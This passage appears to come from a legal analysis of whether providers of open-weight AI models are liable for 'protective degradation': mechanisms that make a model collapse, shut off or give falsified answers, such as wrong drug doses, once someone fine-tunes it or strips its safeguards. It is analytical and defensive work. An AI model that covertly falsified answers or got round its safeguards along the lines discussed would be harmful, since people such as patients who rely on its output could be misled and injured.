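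The warning also has to reach the right person. In *Gomar*, the court looked for authorization from whoever owns or is responsible for the computer that receives the code. The software firm's acceptance of the risk to its own machines does not cover the hospital's machines.

A good motive would not be enough to avoid conviction. The Act exempts lawful investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies, but it has no similar exemption for a company that wants to prevent an attack. *Gomar* rejected any general exception for disabling code that prevents unauthorized use. A first offence normally carries up to a year in prison, or up to ten if it causes one of several listed harms, including damage to ten computers or a loss of $5,000. An offender who recklessly causes a death can go to prison for life. Prosecutors have discretion, though, and seem very unlikely to charge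 a provider that clearly discloses a collapse mechanism.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter on providers. Section 3 makes it an offence to knowingly do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, either intending to impair a program or the reliability of data or being reckless about whether the act will do so. The offender need not have entered the computer. A false trigger could therefore lead to liability in Britain even where the American offence would not apply. The words "reliability of data" also fit falsification better than anything in the American definition.

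A provider could reasonably argue that publishing a file is not an act "in relation to" the computer of everyone who later downloads it. But the section also covers causing an act to be done, and the intention need not concern any particular computer. The knowledge requirement offers more protection, because a provider who honestly believed that fine-tuners had read a warning and accepted the mechanism would not know that it was acting without consent.

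Consent must come from the person responsible for the computer, even if someone else owns the software. In *R v Whitaker* (1993), English magistrates convicted a developer who had used a hidden lock to disable a client's software during a payment dispute. He still owned the copyright, but the contract gave him no right to switch the program off. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company that accepts email does not consent to emails meant to disrupt its system. Similarly, someone who downloads a model consents to running it, but not necessarily to whatever the provider has hidden in it.

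European Union Directive 2013/40 requires member states to make it a crime, at least in cases that are not minor, to seriously hinder or interrupt an information system by interfering with its data, or to damage, alter or suppress the data itself. Either act must be intentional and "without right", meaning without authorisation from the owner or another right holder of the system or part of it, and without permission under national law. A provider who kept the copyright in the weights might claim to be a right holder of part of the system. The same argument failed in *Whitaker*, and it would be odd if everyone who licensed a program to a hospital could lawfully disable the hospital's computers. Still, the requirement of intention makes the Directive narrower than the British Act, and a single spoiled training run may well count as minor.

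### Published code that chose its victims

In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, a free package that helps programs exchange messages, added code to protest against the invasion of Ukraine. If a computer's internet address appeared to be in Russia or Belarus, the code overwrote the user's files with heart symbols. The maintainer soon removed the code, and a later version left a peace message on the user's desktop instead.

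Node-ipc resembles protective degradation in that someone published free code for strangers to use, with a hidden mechanism meant for people he thought deserved it. An internet address was a poor way to identify those people because it could not distinguish a supporter of the war from an opponent, or a Russian ministry from a charity. Many people had the package only because another program depended on it, and they had no more reason to inspect it than a nurse has to inspect the model behind a hospital product.

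On the face of it, the destructive version of node-ipc met every element of the American offence. The maintainer sent the code deliberately, intended it to destroy files, and did not have the users' agreement. No prosecution appears to have followed, so the case illustrates the harm better than the law. Node-ipc was also much worse than SEAM, which leaves the user's other files alone.

### Sellers who switch off a customer

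Revlon, the cosmetics company, hired Logisticon to write software for its warehouses. Revlon was dissatisfied with the first part, withheld some of the payment and cancelled the rest of the contract. In October 1990 Logisticon dialled into Revlon's system, disabled the software and offered to restore it when Revlon paid. Gitter (1993), in *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*, reports that Revlon's two main distribution centres closed for three days and that $20 million in deliveries were delayed. Revlon sued, but the companies settled, so no court decided whether Logisticon had been entitled to disable the software.

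Logisticon called its actions repossession. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind most American commercial law, a creditor with a security interest in goods may take them back when the debtor defaults, or disable equipment that is hard to remove. The creditor must not breach the peace, which mainly means it must not use or threaten violence. Courts have tolerated a good deal of trickery, and in one nineteenth-century case they let creditors keep a piano they had repossessed by posing as piano tuners. Gitter points out that a ban on violence hardly restrains a seller who can disable software by telephone. The debtor normally gets no compensation for lost business, on the theory that it brought the loss on itself.

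Courts have been more willing to accept a shut-off that the contract provided for. In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement* (1991), two farm-equipment dealers stopped paying for leased computers and software, and the supplier deactivated the software remotely. A federal court in Minnesota found that the dealers' default had triggered a cancellation clause and that the contract authorised the supplier's access.

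Customers have won when the disabling mechanism surprised them. In *Franks & Son v. Information Solutions* (1988), an Oklahoma court issued an injunction against a seller for using an undisclosed "drop-dead" device. In *Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems* (1991), a Missouri supplier had to pay punitive damages after locking a customer's system to enforce their contract. These cases still matter because few newer ones have replaced them. Fulmer writes in *Fighting The Software Kill Switch Under California Law* (2026) that California still has no mature body of published decisions on such switches, although its courts generally respect a clear contractual right to suspend a service.

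These cases are of little help to a provider of free weights. Repossession requires a debtor in default, and a person who downloads a free model is not a debtor, even if they break the licence. Copyright law allows a court to impound infringing copies, but Gitter notes that judges have not read this as permission for self-help.

Lenders have since brought the practice to cars through the starter interrupt, a device that stops a car from starting and that a lender can activate remotely within days of a missed payment. In *The Internet of Torts*, Crootof (2019) describes the practice as lawful and mentions its advantages, including fewer confrontations with repossession agents and loans for people who might not otherwise get them. But parents have reported being unable to take a child to an emergency room, and some cars have shut down while idling at an intersection. A contract clause can protect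 the lender from liability for injuries the lender has made more likely, so Crootof wants companies to be liable for foreseeable harm. California takes a narrower approach, requiring dealers that finance their own sales to disclose the device, warn the buyer before using it and leave a way to start the car for 24 hours in an emergency.

### Section 816

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act was meant to give all US states the same law on software licences. The commission that drafts model state laws completed it in 1999, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. Section 816 dealt with "electronic self-help", in which a licensor that has cancelled a licence for breach uses electronic means to enforce its rights.

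The 2000 version of the section prohibited electronic self-help in mass-market transactions. In other transactions, the customer had to agree separately to a term that allowed it. The licensor then had to give at least 15 days' notice to a person the customer had named, explaining the alleged breach and saying whom to contact. Even then, the licensor could not shut off the software if it had reason to know that doing so would substantially harm public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest in a way that substantially affected people outside the dispute. A customer could recover damages for wrongful use of self-help.

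Business customers still objected, because they did not want suppliers to have this power at all. In 2002 the commission amended the section into something close to a complete ban.

Section 816 would not apply directly to most self-disabling weights, even in those two states, because the mechanism acts without the provider first cancelling a licence. Section 605 of the Act allowed code that only prevented a use contrary to the agreement, provided it did not cut customers off from their own information. A provider could argue that a mechanism which blocks the forbidden removal of safeguards is only a restraint of this kind. That argument fails when legitimate fine-tuning triggers the mechanism by mistake, since the licence permits that use. A mechanism that falsifies results also fits section 605 poorly, because it lets the forbidden use continue.

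The section is more useful as evidence of what careful drafters thought fair. Weights built to fail when modified cannot give the user 15 days' notice or a chance to explain. A free model that everyone downloads on the same terms also looks much like a mass-market product, the category in which the drafters first prohibited self-help. A licence to redistribute copies might, however, take the model outside their definition.

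### Counterfeit chips and stranded trains

FTDI, a Scottish company, makes chips that connect electronic devices to a computer's USB port. Counterfeits were common and relied on FTDI's free driver software. In 2014 the company released a driver through Windows Update that changed the identification number stored in counterfeit chips, so that computers no longer recognised them. The licence warned that using the driver with a counterfeit chip might irretrievably damage the chip. Few people read the licence of an automatic update, and many owners did not know that their devices contained a counterfeit. After an outcry, FTDI withdrew the driver within days.

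A later FTDI driver left counterfeit chips connected but made them transmit "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!" in place of the user's data. This corrupted the data, but anyone who looked at the output could see what had happened. A provider who wants to corrupt a stripped model's answers could make the corruption just as obvious. No court appears to have ruled on either driver. The first driver would have been hard to defend under the reasoning of the iPhone case, because FTDI deliberately altered other people's hardware and relied on a warning that damage "may" follow.

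In Poland, regional trains built by Newag refused to start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who reported in December 2023 that the trains' software contained undocumented locks. Some were triggered when a train stood still for too long, and others used satellite positioning to detect when a train was at a competitor's workshop. The researchers also found a hidden sequence of cab controls that released a lock.

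Newag denied installing the locks and sued the workshop and the researchers. Polish authorities opened inquiries. No final judgment appears to have established who wrote the code or whether it broke the law. If the researchers are right, the mechanism reacted to a lawful repair by a competitor the operator had chosen, and passengers who had no part in the dispute lost train service. A model that reacts to every unauthorised change could similarly obstruct independent firms that adapt or repair models.

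### What made the difference

A contract was the best defence in these cases, but only when it authorised the disabling itself. The farm dealers' lease had a cancellation clause, whereas Sony had a clause about updates and the developer in *Whitaker* had only his copyright. An ordinary open-weight licence leaves the provider closer to Sony or the developer. It may forbid removing safeguards, but that does not give the provider permission to damage the user's model. Fulmer advises customers to argue that a seller went beyond the scope of its suspension clause. A legitimate fine-tuner can make the same argument about any mechanism that is triggered by permitted work.

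Notice helped most when people could still act on it. Parziale could have bought another printer, and section 816 gave a business 15 days to pay, object or find other software. Gitter approves of a message on the customer's screen warning that a program will stop after a trial period. A fine-tuner gets no such message from a SEAM model. By the time the model's answers look wrong, the damage may be beyond repair. A provider therefore has to warn people before they download the model.

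Judges and legislators have also been wary of sellers who gain leverage from the harm they cause. The imaging company in *Eisenberg* faced a new licence agreement, and Kalow's firm faced an expensive upgrade. More recently, according to Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control*, the new owners of Futurehome, a Norwegian maker of smart-home hubs, imposed a $117 annual subscription on about 30,000 existing customers and disabled local functions for those who did not pay. The American computer-crime statute separately punishes anyone who, with intent to extort, threatens to damage a protected computer or demands money in connection with damage done to facilitate the extortion. A provider that gives its weights away and demands nothing is in a much better position, but it would lose that advantage if it offered to sell the fine-tuner a working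 copy after the collapse.

The effect on outsiders is the hardest of these for a provider to control. Logisticon knew that it was shutting down warehouses, and a car lender can telephone the borrower before disabling the car. Someone who publishes weights doesn't know whether a derivative is being used to write advertisements or to check doses in a hospital. Section 816 made the licensor responsible for dangers it had "reason to know" about. The provider of a general-purpose model has reason to know that some people will use it for medicine, even if the provider can't identify them.

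## Decide whether the self-disabling model is a defective product

The patient in the Welsh hospital example never saw a licence or a download page, so a warning that the software firm accepted doesn't bind the patient. Courts developed product liability largely for people in this position. A business that sells or distributes a defective product must pay for injuries the defect causes, often even if it was careful. To use this law, the patient must show that a file of weights is a product and that a mechanism the provider installed on purpose can be a defect.

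### Whether published weights are a product

American law has not settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* collects recent rulings on both sides. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In autumn 2023, a federal judge in California treated some design features of social media platforms as products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims go ahead.

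The leading ruling on language models concerns Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. A 14-year-old Florida boy killed himself after long conversations with them, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued. The company argued that the app was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed where they concerned faults in the app itself, but not where they concerned the "ideas or expressions" that users find there, as her order is quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, as AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* reports. She later refused to certify the ruling for an immediate appeal, so it remains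 one trial judge's view.

Her distinction between defects and ideas suits collapse and the built-in shut-off, which are failures of the software itself. Falsification is harder to classify because the injury comes from the content of an answer. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because it concerned the ideas in a book. A planted wrong dose closely resembles an error in that encyclopaedia, but the patient would be complaining about a mechanism that produces wrong answers after the weights are changed, which is closer to a defect than to an author's mistake. No court appears to have decided this question.

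Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is a coordination order that addresses a group of suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. The National Law Review counts twelve cases coordinated in February 2026. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", which in the National Law Review's view would decide the product question if a court agreed. In another case, the plaintiff prefers the service label. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 as the provider of a service with professional responsibilities.

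A provider that publishes weights would find it hard to argue that they are a service, because it hands over a finished file and does nothing further for the user. The CTRAP collapse mechanism, by contrast, is for companies that provide a service by fine-tuning models on customers' data.

The bigger obstacle for an injured person is that open weights are usually free. American product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise commercially distribute a product. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that releases a model for commercial advantage is arguably a commercial distributor, since the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third)* on products includes giving things away to promote other business. A cloud company that publishes a model to attract customers for its computers fits that description, but a university laboratory that publishes one for research almost certainly does not.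 Ramakrishnan is wary of extending the rule to non-commercial releases, because it would then be difficult to exclude a hobbyist who builds a free application on someone else's model.

A plaintiff can sue for negligence whether or not product liability applies. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 over addictive platform features, even though the court would not extend product liability to the platforms, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains.

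Congress could settle by statute whether an AI system is a product. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced, would define it as one and let injured people sue its developer in federal court. PolicyRisk's tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as introduced at the end of August 2026. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

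Other proposals are at least as far from becoming law:

- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a requirement that companies design safe AI products, as Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
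- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, which Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October.

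### Why "it worked as designed" is no defence

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if it matches its design but the design makes it unreasonably dangerous. The defense that a product worked as designed therefore rebuts only a manufacturing defect claim, and in a dispute over the design it is closer to an admission.

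Early airbags, for example, inflated as their makers intended, with enough force to stop an adult man who wasn't wearing a seat belt. In the United States, they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children or short drivers sitting close to the bag. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but regulators still responded by allowing gentler ones and later requiring systems that protect smaller occupants. Airbags of that generation could not detect who was in front of them, and a trigger in the weights likewise can't detect why someone is fine-tuning the model.

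Ramakrishnan objects that "design" is often the wrong word for an AI model, because automated training produces the weights and nobody chooses them individually. If a model has a dangerous tendency that its developer never intended, asking jurors about an alternative design may only confuse them. The objection is weak when the provider deliberately trained the model to fail. It is more persuasive when the model fails by mistake on an unusual but lawful dataset, because the complaint may then be that the provider didn't test enough. The AI LEAD Act would avoid this problem by defining design to include the choice of training data, the training and testing, and any unexpected behaviour that results.

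### Whether a safer design was available

Most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. In California, the injured person first has to prove that the defendant made or distributed the product and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant then has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, lists the severity and likelihood of the harm and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the injured person instead has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The AI LEAD Act would require the same, except where a design is "manifestly unreasonable".

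The comparison between the two designs can be written as

$$H_0-H_1>(B_0-B_1)+C$$

Here $H$ is the expected harm to innocent people, $B$ is the expected benefit of protecting the public, and $C$ is the extra cost of the alternative. The subscript 0 stands for the provider's design and 1 for the alternative. If the inequality holds, the provider should have chosen the alternative. The provider can therefore count in its favour only the protection that the public would lose under the alternative, not the whole value of preventing a biological attack.

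Ordinary refusals are the simplest alternative, and they rarely mislead anyone. But safety removal eliminates them, so a provider can fairly reply that refusals give up most of the benefit of a self-disabling design. A much stronger alternative is to filter the dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. The filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested took little compute and did no apparent damage to unrelated abilities. Filtering comes too late for a model that already exists, but courts generally judge a design as of the time of distribution. A provider that planned from the start to publish its model would struggle to explain why it trained on the material and then added a trap, though it could reasonably answer that the model needed the material for legitimate medical work.

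A model that falsifies its answers may be hardest to defend when compared with one that displays a visible notice. Russinovich's marker experiment showed that a model can learn to print a fixed string once someone has removed its safeguards. A provider might use the same technique to make a stripped model print "this copy no longer works on this topic" instead of a wrong quantity. Concealing the failure has some value, because an attacker who sees the notice knows there is something left to remove. The provider would have to show that this value justifies the risk to someone who trusts the wrong answer.

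An injured person might have more trouble proposing an alternative to SEAM. The obvious improvement would be a model that fails all at once, so that nobody passes on a half-damaged copy. SEAM's inventors did not test that version, so an expert would have to persuade the court that it was feasible. Katz and colleagues made a built-in shut-off that causes the model to fail visibly, but it also blocks all fine-tuning, which is a considerable disadvantage for an open model.

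### What a legitimate fine-tuner expects

Some states also let an injured person win by proving that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their lawsuit against OpenAI over his suicide (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

The Supreme Court of California limited the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). Terri Soule's ankles were badly hurt when a wheel of her Camaro broke loose in a crash and the floor crumpled. The court thought jurors could not know from ordinary experience how a car should perform in that kind of collision, so they should have weighed the design's risks and benefits instead. Fine-tuning seems at least as specialised. However, the court also allowed expert evidence about what users expect when a product has only a small group of users,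 so a software engineer might be able to testify about what fine-tuners expect.

An experienced fine-tuner knows that training a model on one task can make it worse at others, and would not be surprised by a loss of two or three points on a general test. But they would not expect training on harmless data to leave the model producing only strings of "the" and "to", or every training run to fail at the first step, especially when the licence invites modification. These expectations could change if providers used self-disabling mechanisms widely and described them clearly.

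But the test concerns safety, and a model that prints nonsense usually disappoints its users more than it endangers them. The nurse has a better argument about expectations than the software firm. She may know that software makes mistakes, but she wouldn't expect anyone to have trained it to make ones that are hard to notice.

### Shutdowns that protect people and shutdowns that endanger them

American safety rules require the blade of a walk-behind lawnmower to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the control. This makes the mower temporarily useless but safer. Courts may even require this kind of shutdown. Carlos Osorio, who injured his hand on a Ryobi table saw, argued that the saw should have had a sensor that stops the blade when it touches skin. A jury awarded him $1.5 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011).

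Saws with that sensor also have false triggers. Very wet wood can set off the brake, which ruins a replaceable cartridge and usually the blade. The user can see at once what happened, and SawStop, which commercialised the technology, included a bypass mode for cutting conductive materials. Neither SEAM nor Fool's Gold offers a legitimate fine-tuner anything comparable.

Shutdowns are much more dangerous when someone is relying on the machine. In 2014 General Motors began recalling millions of cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while driving. This cut the engine and power steering and could stop the airbags from inflating. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Philips recalled its V60 ventilators in 2022 because an electrical fault could stop them, in some cases without sounding the alarm that would give a nurse time to move the patient to another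 machine.

The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 caused the same problem across many industries. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) recounts how a flawed update to the company's security software crashed the computers the software was meant to protect, disrupting transport and other critical services and causing about $10 billion in losses. Most of these were purely financial losses, which product liability seldom covers.

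The timing of the failure therefore matters as much as its form. If a model fails during training, the firm notices before the hospital depends on it, and the shutdown resembles a saw that won't start. A request in normal use can also trigger Katz and colleagues' mechanism. If the program crashes when a doctor asks about a poison, a patient may be waiting for the answer. A hospital product should then switch to another source of information and tell the doctor it has done so. A model that has partly collapsed or gives false answers is more like the ventilator without an alarm, because it appears to be working.

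### Failure to warn

A product can be defective because it came without a reasonable warning. Under the AI LEAD Act, the injured person would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Proving this would be easy when the developer built the mechanism. The Act would not require a warning about a danger obvious to an ordinary user, but a hidden trigger is not obvious.

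Even then, the injured person normally has to show that a warning would have made a difference. This is hard to prove, so some courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning. Ramakrishnan cites this as an example of judges relaxing the rules on causation. The presumption would help a firm that says it would have chosen another model if warned.

A warning on the download page may reach the software firm but probably not the nurse. Warnings are even less adequate when the modified model falsifies answers. The provider can say that modified copies give false answers on hazardous topics, which might deter some misuse, but it can't tell the nurse which answers are false without also telling an attacker.

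Even a good warning may not excuse a defective design. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a 16-inch tyre exploded after a mechanic put it on a 16.5-inch rim, which a label on the tyre warned against. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because other companies already used a safer design. A provider that discloses falsification must therefore still explain why it didn't use a visible notice.

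### When the user altered the product

A manufacturer can often defend itself by proving that somebody altered the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics press to speed up production, and a 17-year-old worker was injured when his hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for injuries caused by a substantial alteration that defeated a safety feature, even if it could have foreseen the alteration.

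*Robinson* would help a provider sued by the victim of a weapon made with a stripped model, because whoever misused the model had removed its safety feature. It fits the false dose in the hospital example much less well, because there the alteration triggers a danger that the provider installed, whereas the hole in the gate created the danger in *Robinson*. The hospital example is more like a press with a blade that springs out when someone cuts the gate.

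New York later narrowed the defence in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), where a teenage supermarket employee lost his hand in a meat grinder after the supermarket had removed the guard. The same court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about foreseeable alterations even when it isn't liable for the design. A provider that designs a model to fail when modified can hardly argue that modification was unforeseeable.

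The AI LEAD Act would protect a developer from strict liability only if a "substantial modification" was the sole cause of the harm, and it defines that as a change the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. An open licence authorises ordinary fine-tuning, and a trigger for safety removal is evidence that the developer anticipated such removal. The word "reasonably" probably keeps this test from penalising foresight. Safety removal is now so common that a court would expect any provider of open weights to anticipate it, so a careless rival that never considered it would probably lose the defence too.

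Misuse raises the same problem, because the bill covers products that are dangerous when people misuse them in a foreseeable way. Such misuse could include installing an uncensored derivative just to get fewer refusals, then trusting what it says about medicine.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, answers some questions American courts are still debating. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so a derivative released in 2027 could come under the new rules even if the original model did not.

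Suppose the hospital in the example is in Dublin instead of Wales. The directive treats software as a product however it is supplied, and its preamble expressly includes AI systems. Weights seem to qualify because a computer runs them and they determine how the product behaves. The preamble excludes information and the content of digital files, but a provider's argument that weights are only a file of numbers seems weak for the same reason. Weights could also count as a component, which the directive defines to include intangible items.

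The exclusion for information is more of a problem when the model falsifies its answers. In the *Krone* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The European Court of Justice held, under the 1985 directive, that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider would cite *Krone*, and the patient would answer that the newspaper only printed someone's mistake, while the model's own mechanism generated the wrong dose.

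The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, but it covers products that a business supplies free of charge. The preamble also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that users can freely modify and redistribute. Many open-weight models come without their training code, and some licences forbid removing safeguards. A model built to break when modified would be particularly hard to describe as free to modify.

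If a non-commercial model qualifies for the exemption, a firm that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects, but the original developer is not. The Dublin patient would then have a claim against the software firm, which might not have known about the mechanism.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. Warnings alone can't make an unsafe product safe. According to the preamble, a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection can be defective. This suggests that a model that responds dangerously to another foreseeable event, such as fine-tuning, could be defective too. A licence can't limit the provider's liability to an injured person.

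### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's injury from a wrong dose, and resulting lost wages | Yes | Personal injury and the material losses that follow from it |
| The collapsed copy of the model | No | It is the defective product itself |
| The firm's training data or the hospital's records | No | Data used for professional purposes |
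| Computing time and engineers' hours | No | Financial loss without covered damage |
| A home user's private files that the product corrupts | Yes, unless the user can restore them at no cost | Data not used for professional purposes |
| A freelancer's laptop, also used at home | Yes, if the defect damages it | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
| Data on that laptop, partly used for work | No | Any professional use excludes data |

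The directive therefore mostly does not cover collapse, even though a failed training run is the most likely result of a false trigger. A hobbyist might argue that a ruined derivative contains private data as well as the provider's product. This argument is untested, and it fails if the hobbyist can recreate the derivative free of charge from the original file and the training data.

### Proof, defences and modified products

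The injured patient must prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. To make this easier, the directive lets a court order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the case, once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure could help a tester obtain the undefended copy of the model needed to show that the defence caused an error. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets, which would also help keep details of the trigger from attackers.

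If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also have to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the model works internally. Another presumption covers an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. It would help someone injured by a model that prints nonsense, but not someone who believed a fluent false answer. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

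A provider can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It might blame fine-tuning for the failure, but the mechanism was already in the weights at release, even if dormant. A provider can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. This defence looks weak for any provider using these methods from now on, because published research already discusses spillover and false triggers.

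Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer too. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and increases the risk or creates a new hazard. If the provider's risk assessment explains why it installed a trigger that disables the model when it is modified, it would be hard to argue that the modification was unforeseen.

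"Manufacturer's control" also includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to, so fine-tuning within the licence may stay within the provider's control. The provider could then be liable even for a defect that the fine-tuning created. The software firm would still be liable too, since it made the product that the hospital bought. The patient could claim the full amount from either company, and the companies could argue afterwards about how to divide it.

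A business that strips the safeguards in breach of the licence and markets the result is more clearly a new manufacturer. It can defend itself by proving that the defect is in a part it didn't modify, but this is difficult when fine-tuning has changed weights throughout the model. Its wrongdoing would not reduce the original provider's liability to the patient for a defect that was already there.

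### National law

The directive took effect on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so they have to rely on national law. If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state. Anyone advising a provider therefore needs to check the statute in each country where the model is available.

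Those statutes should be similar, because the directive forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient except where it allows them to differ. Countries can decide whether to compensate pain and suffering and, under certain conditions, can remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The new directive doesn't apply in Wales. Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 directive into national law and defines a product as goods or electricity. The patient in the original example would first have to persuade a court that downloaded weights are goods, or else sue for negligence.

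## Decide what the provider owes fine-tuners and downstream users

The European directive helps neither the software firm nor the patient in the Welsh hospital example, so both may have to sue the provider for negligence. Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Negligence law protects the patient much better than the firm, because the patient was physically injured and the firm only lost money.

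### Why the firm usually cannot recover its money

If the firm's fine-tuned model collapses or begins to give false answers, the firm will have wasted rented computing power and will deliver its product late. In most American states, and in England and Wales, the economic loss rule usually prevents it from recovering these losses through a negligence claim. The rule bars claims for financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property.

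In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power to a Birmingham factory while metal was melting in its furnace. The owner recovered the value of the spoiled metal and the profit on that batch, but not the profit on four more batches it could have made before the power returned. If a mechanism burned out a fine-tuning firm's processors, the firm could claim for the processors and the work lost with them. Wasted time on undamaged processors is more like the four missing batches. Calling the collapsed copy damaged property would not help much, because the United States Supreme Court held in *East River v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986) that a commercial product that damages only itself is a matter for contract law.

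Musser gives two reasons for the rule. First, parties to a contract can decide who bears a financial risk. Second, without the rule, a careless person could owe unlimited sums to strangers. The second reason is especially strong for software, because every copy has the same flaws and a flaw can hurt all users at once, which is a risk insurers find hard to cover.

States apply the rule differently. Musser reports that in a 2014 case over a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal judge considered the law of eleven states and found that in six of them the rule did not bar the claims at the outset. Florida applies the rule only in product liability cases, so a firm suing there would want to argue that weights are not a product, while an injured patient would normally argue that they are. New Jersey allows some claims by a particular group whose losses the defendant could foresee. In *People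 Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), an airline could sue after a chemical fire at a rail yard forced the evacuation of its terminal. This exception may not help the firm, because a provider of free weights doesn't know who relies on them.

Musser would let customers sue software developers in tort for economic loss, but only if they have a direct contract with the developer or something close to one. Clients can already sue a careless accountant this way, because they can't judge the accountant's work. The duty would supplement the contract. The hospital could then sue the firm, but the firm couldn't pass the loss on to the provider of a free model. The firm might be able to if it had paid the provider to do the fine-tuning, as the customers of a service using CTRAP would.

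In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi objects to automatic immunity for free releases and compares it to a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. The objection is good when someone gets hurt, since a hospital that treats patients for free still has to treat them carefully. It is less persuasive for the firm's financial losses, because the economic loss rule also protects developers who charge.

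### Whether intentional degradation opens other claims

The economic loss rule doesn't bar claims for intentional wrongs such as fraud. Musser finds near-agreement among reformers that open-source developers should not pay for negligent flaws, but this agreement does not extend to malice. Protective degradation falls between negligence and malice, because the provider installs it on purpose but usually doesn't wish the firm any harm.

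Fraud by concealment is the most promising claim. In *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), the Supreme Court of California held that one party to a contract can sue another for concealment if it breaks a duty independent of the contract and creates a risk the parties did not reasonably contemplate. A hidden mechanism that ruins licensed work could meet that test. But the firm should probably base its claim on the provider's documentation rather than the model's false answers. A claimant in fraud normally has to be among the people the defendant meant to mislead, and the provider meant those answers for people who remove safeguards, whereas it wrote the documentation for everyone who downloads the model. If the documentation invites fine-tuning but omits the mechanism, the firm can argue that this half-truth persuaded it to use the model.

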